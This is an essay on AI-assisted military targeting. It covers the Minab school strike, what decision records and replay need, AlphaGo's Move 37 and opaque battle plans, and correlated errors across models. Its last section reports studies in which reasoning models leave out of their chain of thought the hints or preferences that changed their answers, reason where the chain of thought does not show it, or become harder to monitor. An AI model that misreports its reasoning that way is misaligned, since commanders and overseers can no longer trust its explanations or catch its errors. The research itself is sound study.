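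Rona (2026), in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission’s Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, finds the same report convincing on Iran's crimes against its own people, but thinks it could have included more to make a convincing case against the United States. The legal label is also open to question. An indiscriminate attack, in its plainest form, is one that the attacker does not direct at a specific military objective. At Minab the attacker aimed at one building and hit it, apparently believing it was military. A critic could call that a breach of the duty to verify rather than an indiscriminate attack.

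The American government has not answered these points in detail. A White House spokeswoman said that only the Iranian regime had committed war crimes in the conflict. The State Department said it gave the findings no credibility, because the administration had withdrawn from the Human Rights Council over what it regards as bias. Trump had said in June that "nobody" attacked the school on purpose, but that does not contradict the mission's findings, since recklessness does not require intending to hit a school.

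The Pentagon's report could settle much of this. The department opened an independent investigation in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike, but CNN reported that it delayed the intelligence review, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. In October, unnamed sources told Bloomberg that officials planned to hold the report until after the November midterm elections at the earliest. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reports this alongside the Pentagon's public position that the investigation was still going on, although officials described it as all but complete for months. A House bill would require the department to give a committee the final report within 30 days of its completion, but that period would not begin while the investigation officially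 remained open.

The department had apparently still not published the report at the start of December, after the elections. On 22 November an Iranian vice-president said that Tehran was pursuing legal proceedings in the United States and four European countries over the strike, according to Báo Gia Lai. Mehr reported that month that the Republican congressman Thomas Massie had introduced articles of impeachment against Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, and had blamed the school strike on Hegseth's removal of rules meant to limit civilian deaths.

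### Whether to blame the process or the software

In *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, Crootof (2026) argued in April that the fault lay in how the Pentagon selects targets. American forces had made such mistakes without AI. They killed at least 42 people at a medical facility in Afghanistan in 2015, and ten civilians, seven of them children, in another strike there in 2021. A study of more than 2,000 incidents found that misidentification caused half of all cases of civilian harm in Afghanistan. Starting in 2022, the Pentagon published a plan and a formal policy, hired about 166 people and set up institutions to reduce civilian harm. Crootof writes that under Hegseth it abandoned these policies, cut the posts and closed the institutions.

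Later reports support her. Officials cited by Bloomberg also named cuts in civilian-protection staff as a cause. Mehr adds that Centcom's team had shrunk from ten people to one and that nobody on it had examined the Minab site. Mehr has an obvious interest, but says it is relaying Bloomberg.

The strike has a close precedent that involved no language model. In May 1999 an American bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. George Tenet, the director of the CIA, told Congress that the agency had picked the wrong building and that the databases used to check the target still listed the embassy at the address it had left in 1996.

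This does not necessarily clear AI targeting of blame. If officers skipped a check because they expected Maven to make it, the software contributed to the error even though it worked as designed. Crootof's argument allows for this. She warns that people defer to machines and that AI spreads bad data faster, and she doubts that contractors can serve as a safeguard, since they do not pay for defects in their products. She argues that the department chose to build a process with these weaknesses. She also wants a system to compensate civilians harmed by accident. Neither American nor international law now guarantees such compensation, and the United States has announced none for the families in Minab.

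Suppose Claude had proposed the school as a target and an officer had asked why. Claude might have answered that the database listed the building as an IRGC naval facility, that it adjoined other military buildings, and that such facilities had high priority. Even if this explanation were perfectly faithful to what produced the output, the school would have stayed on the list. The reported failure was in the information's provenance, meaning its recorded source, date and history. Including the date of the entry in the explanation might have helped, because an officer who read "last confirmed seven years ago" might have stopped. But a label on the database entry could have given her the same information without any account of the model's reasoning.

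Tracing the target back to its evidence would not have been enough either, because the trail would have ended at the database entry. The 2019 note was in a different tool, so even a complete log of what the targeting staff consulted could have left out the one document that would have saved the school. Records also need to link forward, so that when an analyst reports that a site has changed, the report reaches every target that depends on the old description.

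### What "traceable" means in American and NATO policy

In February 2020, when Mark Esper was defence secretary, the Defense Department adopted five ethical principles for AI. Under the one headed "Traceable", relevant personnel should have "an appropriate understanding of the technology, development processes, and operational methods", including through "transparent and auditable methodologies, data sources, and design procedure and documentation". In October 2026 Esper told Bloomberg that the government should acknowledge its mistakes and fix them.

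NATO's AI strategy of October 2021 includes a similar principle, "Explainability and Traceability", under which AI applications are to be "appropriately understandable and transparent, including through the use of review methodologies, sources, and procedures". This includes verification and validation by NATO or its members. NATO bought its own version of the Maven Smart System in 2025, so the principle now covers software closely related to the system in use on the day of the strike.

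Both texts concern the system more than individual decisions. A military could document how engineers built and tested Maven, train its officers well and satisfy either principle on a generous reading, without keeping a record of the date of the photograph used for any particular target. The American phrase "data sources" comes closest to covering what went wrong at Minab, but it doesn't require anyone to record how old the data is.

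It is doubtful whether the American principle still binds anyone. It was never a statute, and victims and foreign governments cannot enforce it. A 2023 directive requires AI in autonomous weapons to conform to the principles, but Maven supports human decisions and probably falls outside it. In January 2026 Hegseth issued a new AI strategy for the department. It prioritizes speed, describes moving too slowly as a greater risk than imperfect alignment, and allows officials to waive requirements that Congress has not written into law. It does not appear to repeal the 2020 principles, so they probably remain department policy on paper. But an official under pressure to field a system quickly could set them aside without having to tell anyone outside the department.

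### What a decision record should contain

A useful record of a decision begins with the inputs. For each one, it should give the source and the dates when someone collected it and last confirmed it. A file copied yesterday can carry yesterday's date even if the photograph inside is seven years old. The record should also name the databases that nobody searched. At Minab, it would have listed the analysts' notes as not connected.

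An investigator also needs the model's version and settings, the instructions it received and the state of the databases it could read at that moment. Companies replace models often. In October 2026, Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said of Anthropic's AI at the Pentagon that "it's already been replaced" (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). An investigator can now examine the model that ran in February only if they know exactly which one it was and somebody kept a copy.

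The record should include the system's exact output, any score, and the alternatives that the system ranked lower or the staff considered. If it was possible to wait a day for a new photograph, a reader should be able to tell whether someone rejected that option or nobody thought of it.

The record should then show what the reviewer had on her screen and for how long. A file may contain a photograph of a playground, but a reviewer who saw only a summary card would not have seen it. This field might matter more than any other to the UN mission's charge of recklessness, because it bears on what the reviewer knew when she approved the target. Time on screen is a crude measure, since she may leave a file open without reading it, but it can show that she had too little time to read it, for example if a four-page file was open for only ten seconds.

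For each check, the record should include who made it, the source they used, and the result. The source matters because a check against the database that supplied the original evidence only repeats that evidence. The record should end with the name of the person who approved the action, the time of approval, their authority to approve it, and their reason in their own words.

A major command could fill in such a form 1,000 times in a day, because the software already has most of the contents, including dates, versions, outputs and screen times, and can save them automatically. If the parts that a human must write take two minutes per target, 1,000 targets take about 33 hours of work, which is little for a staff of that size. A more serious risk than the workload is that tired people will paste the same sentence into every approval. An inspector could spot this fairly easily by comparing the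 entries, and would learn something important about how the staff were working.

### Reconstructing a decision and replaying it

Reconstructing a decision means working out from saved evidence what the system received, what it produced, what the officer saw and what she did. Replaying it means running the system again on the same input. People who ask for traceability often want both, but a saved output is enough for a reconstruction even when nobody can replay the system exactly, just as a court can use a recording of a phone call that nobody could repeat word for word.

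Language models are hard to replay because they can give different outputs to the same input. At each step, a model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the software usually picks one at random according to these probabilities. An operator can make the software always pick the most probable token by setting a control called the temperature to zero. This should make answers to the same input identical, but they often still differ.

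In September 2025 Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab published a test of this in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. They asked a large Qwen model, made by the Chinese company Alibaba, to tell them about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero, and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed at the 103rd, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

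The cause begins with rounding. Computers round numbers to a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can change the result. If a typical program starts with 10²⁰, adds 0.1 and then subtracts 10²⁰, it gets 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding. If it subtracts 10²⁰ before adding 0.1, it gets 0.1. A model's answer depends on billions of additions, and when two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny difference can decide which ranks first.

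That alone would not make the answers vary, because a computer could use the same order every time. He and colleagues found that the order depends on how many requests the server is handling. To save time, a server processes requests from different users together in batches, and the size of the batch affects how the chip divides up its sums. One user's answer can therefore depend on how many requests other users are sending. When the team rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer mattered, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate test with a smaller model, the rewrite slowed a job from 26 seconds to 42.

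How the military runs the models inside Maven is not public. If it runs them in the usual way, an investigator who asks the same model the same question when the system is quiet could get a different answer from the one an officer got when it was busy during a war. A single mismatch would therefore not show that anybody had falsified the log.

A change in the data would distort a replay far more. If somebody corrected the entry for the school the day after the strike, as they should, a model reading the live database would classify the building as a school. A careless investigator could then conclude that the system had worked and the officer had ignored its output. To prevent this, the military would have to keep a copy of the data as it was when the model originally read it.

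Even an exact replay shows only what the system does with that input. A fully predictable program would propose the school as a target every time, as long as the old entry remained. An investigator can learn more by deliberately changing something. She could give the model a recent photograph, run it 100 times and count how often it still proposes the strike. This would show whether fresh imagery would have affected the recommendation, which no log of the original decision could show.

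### A record for an invented target

The following entries describe an invented target, a building that a database lists as an army vehicle depot.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Proposal | Strike on Building 31, 9 June 2026, 14:02 |
| Input: classification | Target database: "army vehicle depot"; an analyst made the entry in March 2015; no later revision |
| Input: imagery | One satellite photograph of the building, 20 May 2018 |
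| Input: recent report | "Military vehicles in the town", 2 June 2026; gives no street or building |
| Sources nobody searched | Analysts' notes (no connection); commercial maps |
| Model and settings | Planning assistant 4.1; temperature 0; instruction text 12; database copy of 9 June, 06:00 |
| Output | Strike with one cruise missile; confidence 0.93; rank 212 of 640 |
| Alternatives | New photograph possible within 26 hours; nobody requested it |
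| What the reviewer saw | Summary card for 48 seconds; she did not open the photograph |
| Checks | Coordinates match the target database; the building is not on the list of protected sites |
| Approval | Name and rank of the approving officer, 14:11; ground: "confirmed depot, recent activity" |

The full record is much less reassuring than the summary card would have been. The card could truthfully have shown that three sources supported the strike, that the newest was a week old and that the target had passed two checks. But the report of 2 June mentions only the town, not the building. The coordinate check compared the proposal with the database it came from, so it could catch a typing error but not a false description. The list of protected sites would help only if someone had noticed that the building was no longer a depot and added it. Apart from the photograph of 2018, which the reviewer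 did not open, everything that identifies Building 31 as a depot goes back to what one analyst wrote in 2015.

A rule that blocked targets whose newest information was more than a year old would have let this one through, because of the report about vehicles. The rule would have to apply to the evidence for the claim that makes the building a target, which is that Building 31 is a depot. That evidence was last seen in May 2018 at the latest, and the approving officer could have learned this before 14:11 if the software had put the date on the card. She would also have seen that a new photograph was 26 hours away. A depot will normally still be there the next day, so unless she could name something that made the strike urgent, she should have waited. The confidence of 0.93 was no reason to strike sooner, because the model calculated it from the same old entry.

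## AlphaGo's Move 37 and battle plans no commander would choose

At Minab, a recent photograph could have shown an officer that the target was a school. But if a planning system proposes a whole course of action, such as sending tanks where every trained officer would send infantry, no photograph can show her whether it will work. If her staff think the plan is a mistake, they may be right, or the plan may be better than anything they would have thought of. The best-known example of a recommendation that was better than experts realised comes from the board game Go.

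### Game two in Seoul

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 lines by 19, and whoever surrounds more of the board wins. In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo played five games in Seoul against Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world. On the 37th move of game two, AlphaGo placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, diagonally above one of Lee's stones on the fourth line. Players normally avoid this move, called a shoulder hit, that far from the edge because it lets the opponent take too much territory along the edge.

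The philosopher Thomas Simpson, in *AlphaGo's Move 37 and Its Implications for AI-Supported Military Decision-Making*, quotes experts' reactions from a documentary about the match. One commentator called the move "totally unthinkable". Fan Hui, the European champion, had lost to AlphaGo the previous autumn and was a judge in Seoul. He recalled thinking, "It's just bad; we don't know why; it's just bad." Demis Hassabis (2026), the head of DeepMind, says in *From games to biology and beyond* that about a hundred moves later the stone was exactly where AlphaGo needed it to win. Fan Hui came to admire how the move connected all the stones played before it, and Lee called it creative and beautiful. AlphaGo won the match by four games to one.

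AlphaGo calculated a one in 10,000 chance that a human player would choose Move 37, as Fan Hui explains on Google Arts & Culture. DeepMind had first trained the program on games between human experts, which taught it which moves people find plausible, and then had it play hundreds of thousands of games against itself. The one in 10,000 figure does not measure how good the move was. AlphaGo chose it because its search, guided by what it had learned from playing itself, estimated that it offered the best chance of winning.

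Some of AlphaGo's other strange moves were mistakes. It made several in game four, after Lee played an unexpected move and AlphaGo misjudged the position. A spectator who knew only that no human would have played these moves could not have told them from Move 37.

This makes it unusually hard to justify acting on such recommendations. Someone who can't follow a system's reasoning can usually ask an expert whether the output looks sensible. But if the experts like a plan, they might well have proposed it themselves, so the system has added little. If they dislike it, that is some evidence that the plan is bad, but they would also dislike a plan that was better than theirs for reasons they couldn't see. If a commander rejects every plan her staff dislikes, she will miss any that are good in the way Move 37 was, but if she accepts them all, she has no protection against mistakes like those AlphaGo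 made in game four.

### Simpson's argument

Simpson credits Move 37 with "unpredictable brilliance" and expects military planning systems to show it too. In his example, a system proposes sending a main battle tank into a town. An army would normally send soldiers on foot, since infantry can easily ambush a tank there. The system may have calculated that the streets hold almost no enemy infantry and that a tank can break through the positions the enemy is still preparing on the far side, but the commander sees only the proposal. Simpson expects the greatest advantage to come from plans like this, because they can catch an enemy off balance and exploit its errors.

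The commander can follow her own judgement and defend her decision afterwards by citing accepted military doctrine, but then she gives up the advantage. If she considers following the system, she can judge its plan only by how reliable its plans are in general. Simpson argues that she cannot assess this plan on its merits, because it contradicts the principles she would use to assess it.

The job of establishing how reliable the system is belongs mainly to the people who tested it, bought it and approved it for operations, not to the commander. Simpson concludes that if she uses it as they instructed, most of the responsibility for the outcome moves from her to them. He applies this to the system's ordinary recommendations as well as its surprising ones, so she would no longer get the credit for victories or the blame for defeats. He predicts a "post-heroic era" in which nobody admires generals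 for their instinct.

Simpson argues that people are not necessarily responsible for every action they approve. The example is an imagined naval gun that has to hit 1,000 incoming targets in five seconds and fires only while an operator holds down a button. The operator is formally in control but cannot judge any individual shot. A military that held her liable for a mistake would be exploiting her to avoid taking responsibility itself. Simpson thinks the commander is in a similar position, despite having more time, because she has no way of judging what she approves.

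The people who authorised the system may not be to blame either. Suppose they tested it properly, the harm they expected it to do to innocent people was proportionate to the good, it exposed civilians to less risk than an army without it would, and no available technology could have lowered that risk further. If a plan then leads to the death of a family, somebody is still responsible for the system, but perhaps nobody did anything wrong. Simpson, who takes these conditions from earlier work with Vincent Müller on autonomous weapons, calls this a "blameworthiness gap".

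Such gaps also occur without AI. A bridge can collapse in a storm that no competent engineer would have planned for, and the victims' families can still demand an inquiry and compensation. But institutions can claim a gap where there isn't one. When each group can blame another, as the military and Palantir could after Minab, carelessness can pass for bad luck. The law limits how much responsibility can shift, because a procurement office cannot take over the commander's duty under Article 57 to verify her targets.

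### What a track record in war would have to show

Simpson's commander relies on the system's general reliability, so somebody must have measured it. Reliability is easy to measure in Go because the rules never change, every game ends with a score, and AlphaGo could practise under the same rules as in the match. Simpson concedes that war is different. A commander can train with a system many times before a campaign, but the system's value depends on how well it predicts an enemy who took no part in the training. The enemy also adapts to her methods, so the system's record from the spring may be out of date by the autumn.

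The outcome of a battle does not show whether the commander chose the better plan, because nobody finds out how the alternative would have gone. Simpson acknowledges in a note that nobody can know even afterwards which plan carried less risk. Simulations can compare plans, but only under the conditions their designers chose. Simpson describes a series of simulated dogfights in which an AI pilot beat a human 5–0, partly by flying straight at the opponent and firing head-on. Air forces forbid this in training because the aircraft may collide. He notes that winning in the simulator does not show how well the tactic would work in the air.

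A good overall record could also hide a bad record on surprising plans. Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations in exercises and 900 of them turn out well. Of the 1,000, 950 are conventional, and 880 of those succeed. The other 50 are plans that no officer would have chosen, and only 20 of those succeed. A figure of 90% reliability in the manual would be accurate, but a commander looking at a surprising plan should expect it to fail more often than not. To know this, she needs a separate record for surprising recommendations, which will be short because they are rare.

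A plan may also surprise the commander because the system's aim differs from hers. AlphaGo maximised its chance of winning and ignored the margin, so it would choose a 90% chance of a narrow win over an 89% chance of a crushing one. This is harmless in Go. But a planning system designed only to maximise the chance of taking a town would choose a plan that caused hundreds more deaths if it raised that chance from 89% to 90%. Her staff would be right to call that plan reckless, even if the system's predictions were accurate.

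Simpson's claim that the commander can judge only the system as a whole seems too strong, even on his own example. She may not know why the system chose the tank, but her staff can ask what must be true for the plan to work. The streets must contain few enemy infantry, the road must bear a tank's weight, and the enemy must not have finished their positions. A drone could check the first and last of these within the hour. If the streets are full of soldiers with anti-tank weapons, the system's general reliability no longer matters much. If all three conditions hold, the plan is less baffling. This method fails when a plan depends on a pattern that nobody can name, as Move 37 seems to have done for those watching. The commander can then still limit the risk, for example by holding back a reserve or starting with a reversible step.

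### Consent and the duty to comply

Simpson considers an objection from medicine, where some ethicists worry that unexplained recommendations undermine patients' trust and autonomy even if they improve treatment. He agrees that this can justify limits in a hospital. A patient may refuse a treatment because nobody can explain it, even if this worsens her odds, since the risk is hers to take. He replies that soldiers consented to serious risk when they joined up and must follow orders once deployed. Their commander must not expose them to more danger than the campaign requires, so she may not add to it just to have an explanation. If a system's plan would achieve her objective better or at less risk, and her military knows this, Simpson argues that she has a duty to follow it.

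The reply depends on soldiers' consent. Simpson limits it to professional militaries, which leaves out conscripts, and civilians near the fighting have not consented. To protect civilians, he separately requires that the system lower the risk to them, but checking this takes the same measurements that are missing. Volunteers also accept only necessary risks, and a commander who sends one into a town in a tank must have some reason to think that the risk is necessary.

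The duty's even more demanding condition is that the military must know the plan is better. Simpson has already said that nobody can know this about a particular surprising plan, before or after the event. He could answer that the military need only know that following the system works better on average. But then the duty applies only where someone has measured that average for plans of this type against a similar enemy. In most wars nobody will have done so, and the commander will be free to refuse the plan.

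### Hill and Blair's proposal: agreement in place of explanation

Andrew Hill of the US Army War College and Dustin Blair, an army officer, accept much of Simpson's picture but want a test for each recommendation. *Alien Oracles* (Hill and Blair, 2025) begins with Ulysses S. Grant's 1863 campaign against Vicksburg. Grant left his supply lines behind and marched deep into enemy territory to attack the city from the rear. His subordinate William Tecumseh Sherman expected a disaster but followed orders, and the city fell. Hill and Blair expect advanced AI to produce plans that look just as wrong to commanders. Unlike those commanders, however, Sherman knew the plan's author well and could argue with him. The campaign is also famous because it worked, and many other reckless marches failed.

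Hill and Blair argue that the more creative a plan is, the harder it is for people to understand. A system may offer a comforting explanation that has little to do with its calculations, which they compare to a parent explaining presents with a story about Santa Claus. They also think that teaching officers to be more sceptical would lose too much time. In a simulated Taiwan crisis that the Carnegie Endowment studied in 2024, leaders slowed their decisions by questioning the system's logic.

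Hill and Blair base their alternative on artillery practice, in which two teams separately calculate where to aim a gun and the mission goes ahead only if their answers match within a set tolerance. They would give the same military problem to several independently developed AI systems, perhaps with different algorithms or training data. If the systems converge on similar answers, the recommendation goes to the commander, a step they call "calibration by consensus". If the answers conflict, a person investigates whether bad data, a hidden bias or erratic behaviour caused the conflict. They call this "calibration by disagreement" and compare it to adjusting fire, in which gunners expect the first shell to miss and use the miss to correct their aim.

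The artillery check is good at catching slips, because two teams working from the same data should get the same answer. A mismatch shows that at least one made a mistake. The check cannot catch an error in the data they share. Two teams given the coordinates of the school in Minab would have agreed on how to hit it. The comparison with adjusting fire is weaker still. An observer sees where the shell lands and can tell the gunners how far off they were. A disagreement between two planning systems comes before there is any result to observe, and it does not show which of them is wrong.

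Consensus may also filter out the plans that Hill and Blair want to keep. Bailey points out in a personal blog post, *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?*, that chance plays a part in training. A second AlphaGo trained on the same human games might never have explored moves like Move 37 while playing itself, and so might never have learned their value. If DeepMind had required two such programs to choose the same move, it might have lost the best move of the match. A better rule would let one system propose a plan and have the others assess whether it would work. A program that would not have found Move 37 might still rate it highly when shown it, though it might also have the same bias against it as the experts.

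### What agreement is worth

A commander can rely more on this agreement if the systems rarely make the same mistakes. Suppose she asks two systems a yes-or-no question, such as whether a plan will take the bridge by dawn, and each is right 90% of the time. If their errors are independent, both are right in 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of cases and both are wrong in 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%. They therefore agree in 82% of cases, and when they agree they are right 81 times out of 82, or 98.8% of the time.

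Now suppose their errors have a correlation of 0.5, on a scale where 0 means the systems err independently and 1 means they always err together. For two systems with the same error rate *e* and correlation *r*, the chance that both are wrong is *e*² + *r* × *e* × (1 − *e*). With *e* = 0.1, that is 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09, or 5.5%. The chance that both are right rises by the same amount, to 85.5%. They agree 91% of the time, and in about 94% of those cases they are right. Agreement therefore lowers the risk of error from 10% to about 6%, though the commander may have thought it was close to 1%.

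| Correlation between errors | How often the systems agree | How often they are right when they agree |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82% | 98.8% |
| 0.25 | 86.5% | 96.2% |
| 0.5 | 91% | 94.0% |
| 0.75 | 95.5% | 91.9% |
| 1 | 100% | 90% |

The more often the systems agree, the less informative their agreement is. If two systems almost always give the same answer and each is wrong 10% of the time, they are usually wrong in the same cases. An officer might be wrongly reassured by their agreement.

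### How far language models share errors

Language models from different companies share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one leaderboard of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% by chance. On another, they did so 42% of the time, against 13% by chance. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even those from different companies. A military that buys the two best systems on the market to check each other may therefore find that they make the same mistakes.

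Newer models show the same pattern. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, October 2026) reported on 15 models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Models that got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. The vote did worse partly because of shared errors and partly because several of the models were weak. Some of the hardest questions also referred to documents the models had not been given, which would cause any group of systems to make errors together.

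These figures count identical wrong answers, so they don't fit the formula directly. A yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, and the result depends on how often both systems are wrong at once. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this for nine models from seven developers, on tasks such as judging whether one sentence followed from another. Kohli counted an answer as wrong if it differed from the majority answer of 100 people. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39. With that correlation, the two systems in the example would be right about 95% of the time when they agreed.

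Adding more models helps very little. Kohli uses a standard formula that divides the number of voters by 1 plus the correlation times the number of other voters. For nine models this is 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 independent votes. Adding similar models can never raise the total above about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same quality would have been right 99.99% of the time. Kohli found that shared difficulty explained only a small part of this gap, although some of the sentences were ambiguous enough that people disagreed about them too.

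A panel can still sometimes improve on its best member, but by much less than its size suggests. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of automatic labelling for online shops, found an error correlation of 0.34 between models from different families and 0.53 within a family. Its 21 judges were equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes, but together they outperformed each judge alone. Kohli's panel only matched its best member or did worse.

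Forecasting is closer to what a commander needs, and there the reported correlation is higher. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google for the probability of "yes" on 568 real questions that had since been settled, and found an average error correlation of 0.77. This figure probably overstates the problem, because Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. If one forecaster answered 40% to every question and another answered 60%, their errors would correlate perfectly, even though neither forecast used any information about the questions. The models were also from an older generation.

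None of these studies tested battle plans. Military planning systems that engineers built separately might share fewer errors than language models, which learn from much of the same public text. But if two systems are given the same intelligence about the enemy, they will share its errors even if they work differently. A military could measure how often two systems are wrong together by testing them on questions with known answers from past exercises. For example, if each system answered 90% of 200 questions correctly, both would be wrong on about two questions if their errors were independent, and on about 11 if their errors had a correlation of 0.5. Until someone has run such a test, a commander should treat agreement between two systems as modest support for a plan.

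### Wood and Rebera on practical judgment

The philosophers Nathan Wood and Andrew Rebera focus instead on the person using the system in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (July 2026). They argue that experience and good character let a commander see what matters in a situation in ways that no rule can capture. She might notice that an enemy soldier is bathing, and hesitate to kill him even though the law allows it. They think she can apply the same skill to the system itself. An animal handler learns to read the small signs that a dog is tired or confused without knowing how its brain works, and an operator can likewise learn when a system is near its limits.

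Simpson leaves the commander little to do except accept the plan, but Wood and Rebera give her a difficult decision about whether to use the system at all. They argue that by default she should not use an opaque system unless it clearly improves matters, and should prefer a predictable program or a human subordinate. They treat judgment as a resource that runs out as she gets tired or overloaded. In their example, a commander is coping with an enemy build-up but expects that she would not cope if a second front opened. She may then hand over some tasks, such as launching interceptors at incoming missiles, to save her judgment for decisions that need it more.

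They also answer two objections. If a commander lacks the character to make this choice well, her superior should make it for her, as superiors already do with other decisions. If using the system might erode her skills, she should delegate only when she would otherwise run out of judgment, so that she ends the day with almost none left. The second answer is hard to accept, because a commander in that state cannot respond well to an attack at midnight, and tired people are poor judges of how tired they are.

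A more basic difficulty is that commanders may have too little experience with surprising plans to judge them by intuition. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein concluded in 2009 that expert intuition is trustworthy only where the environment is regular and people get enough feedback to learn from it. An animal handler sees thousands of responses and soon learns which were wrong. A commander may see a handful of surprising plans in her career and never learn whether the alternatives would have been better. Even Fan Hui, who had a lifetime of feedback at Go and had played AlphaGo himself, intuitively judged Move 37 to be bad.

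Wood and Rebera do not offer judgment as a substitute for technical tests and institutional rules. It is probably most useful for routine tasks, where an operator sees the results every day. But they note that developers may retrain a system within weeks, before anyone has fully reviewed it. An operator who has learned when to distrust one version may have to start again with the next, and may not know the system has changed unless somebody tells her.

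## Reasoning models: are the reasons they state the real ones?

AlphaGo could not explain to Fan Hui why it had played Move 37. But if a planning system runs on a language model, a commander can ask why it recommends sending a tank into the town and get a fluent answer within seconds. Developers train many current systems, called "reasoning models", to write a long text, the chain of thought, before they answer. In it the model compares options, does sums and corrects mistakes, so it reads like a record of how the model reached its answer. It matters to anyone who would act on the answer whether that record is accurate.

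### The hint experiment

Researchers can test a chain of thought by planting a reason and checking whether the model mentions it. They use this method because nobody has a list of the model's true reasons to compare with the stated ones. They give the model a multiple-choice question and note its answer, say B, then ask the same question with a clue added, such as a remark that a Stanford professor believes the answer is D. If the model now answers D, the clue probably made the difference, because nothing else changed. A chain of thought that mentions the professor is faithful in that respect. If it gives only reasons from the subject matter, it has left out what changed the answer.

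Miles Turpin and colleagues ran an early version in 2023 with GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0, which wrote out their steps only when asked. In one variant, the prompt began with worked examples whose correct answer was always option A, and the models then tended to choose A. The planted biases lowered accuracy by as much as 36%. The researchers read 426 explanations that supported a biased answer, and only one mentioned the bias.

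In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested two reasoning models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. They gave the models six kinds of hint about the answer. Some appealed to an expert's opinion or to an answer the model had supposedly given earlier, while others hid the answer in the question's metadata or claimed that it came from unauthorised access. They counted only cases where the model switched to the hinted answer, and corrected for switches that would have happened by chance. Claude's reasoning mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek's in 39%. Chains of thought that omitted the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so brevity does not explain the omissions.

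Chen's team also trained models on questions with hints that pointed to wrong answers, and rewarded the models for giving those answers. The models learned to follow the hints almost every time, but in most settings they mentioned them in under 2% of cases. When asked what increases the risk of cancer, one model chose fish and wrote a long justification that did not mention the hint pointing to that answer.

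These experiments may exaggerate the problem, because a model can follow a simple hint without writing anything down. In 2025 METR, an organisation that tests AI models, repeated the experiment with hints so complicated that the models had to work through them in writing. Their reasoning then almost always showed that they had used the hint. A planning system's chain of thought would therefore probably show a long calculation of fuel and travel times, but it might not show a tendency to agree with the general, because a model can do that without working through any steps in writing.

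Models can also do reasoning that does not appear in their text. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) found that several leading models became more accurate when researchers added meaningless filler tokens to the prompt or answer. The filler contained no reasoning, so the computation that improved the answers must have happened inside the model.

### Results on newer models

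*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) repeated the hint experiment on 12 models that anyone can download. In 10,276 cases a written hint moved a model to the planted wrong answer, and the model's reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. Individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, and larger ones did not do consistently better. Models acknowledged 79.4% of the hints that claimed to come from unauthorised access, but only 53.9% of the professor's opinions and 35.5% of the claims about their own earlier answers. The two lower rates are a concern for a headquarters, where senior people's opinions and earlier assessments are common.

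The higher average does not show that models have become more honest since 2025. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test and 39% in Anthropic's. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgement and possible updates to the model. Classifying the same 10,276 cases by a second method raised the average from 69.7% to 82.6%. A faithfulness score therefore means little unless the reader knows which hints and scoring rule produced it.

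In a rough keyword count, Young found references to the hint in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. An officer who sees only the answer and a tidy rationale would miss most of these admissions, and so would an investigator, unless the decision record included the full chain of thought.

A planning system gets most of its information from databases and documents rather than from the user's question. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues...*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested what difference this makes. They gave 15 models evidence of a user's preferences, such as emails suggesting that the user was politically conservative, and asked whether a county should resettle Afghan refugees. The evidence appeared either in the user's message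 or in the result of a search the model had supposedly run. It was either a plain summary or raw material from which the model had to infer the preference. They then checked whether the reasoning included a stated intention to tailor the answer.

All 15 models disclosed their tailoring less often when the evidence came through a search than when it came in the user's message. They also disclosed it less often when they had to infer the preference. The difference in disclosure between the two channels was 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 and 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Instructing the models to attribute every piece of information to its source narrowed the gap in undisclosed tailoring for seven models and widened it for four. For some of the seven, the gap narrowed mainly because the models more often tailored to the user's message without disclosing it.

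Gema and colleagues also asked another model, GPT-5.6-Luna, to spot the tailored answers. Given one tailored and one untailored transcript, it would rate the tailored one as more likely to be tailored 71–73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Reading the chain of thought improved this by at most two percentage points, and made no detectable difference when the evidence had come through a search. These tests concerned opinions rather than military facts, and language models did the scoring. Still, an officer has little reason to expect a system's output to show when something in its files has influenced it.

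OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) reported that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, had less monitorable reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that the reasoning gave observers less help in detecting misbehaviour.

### What a model can put into words

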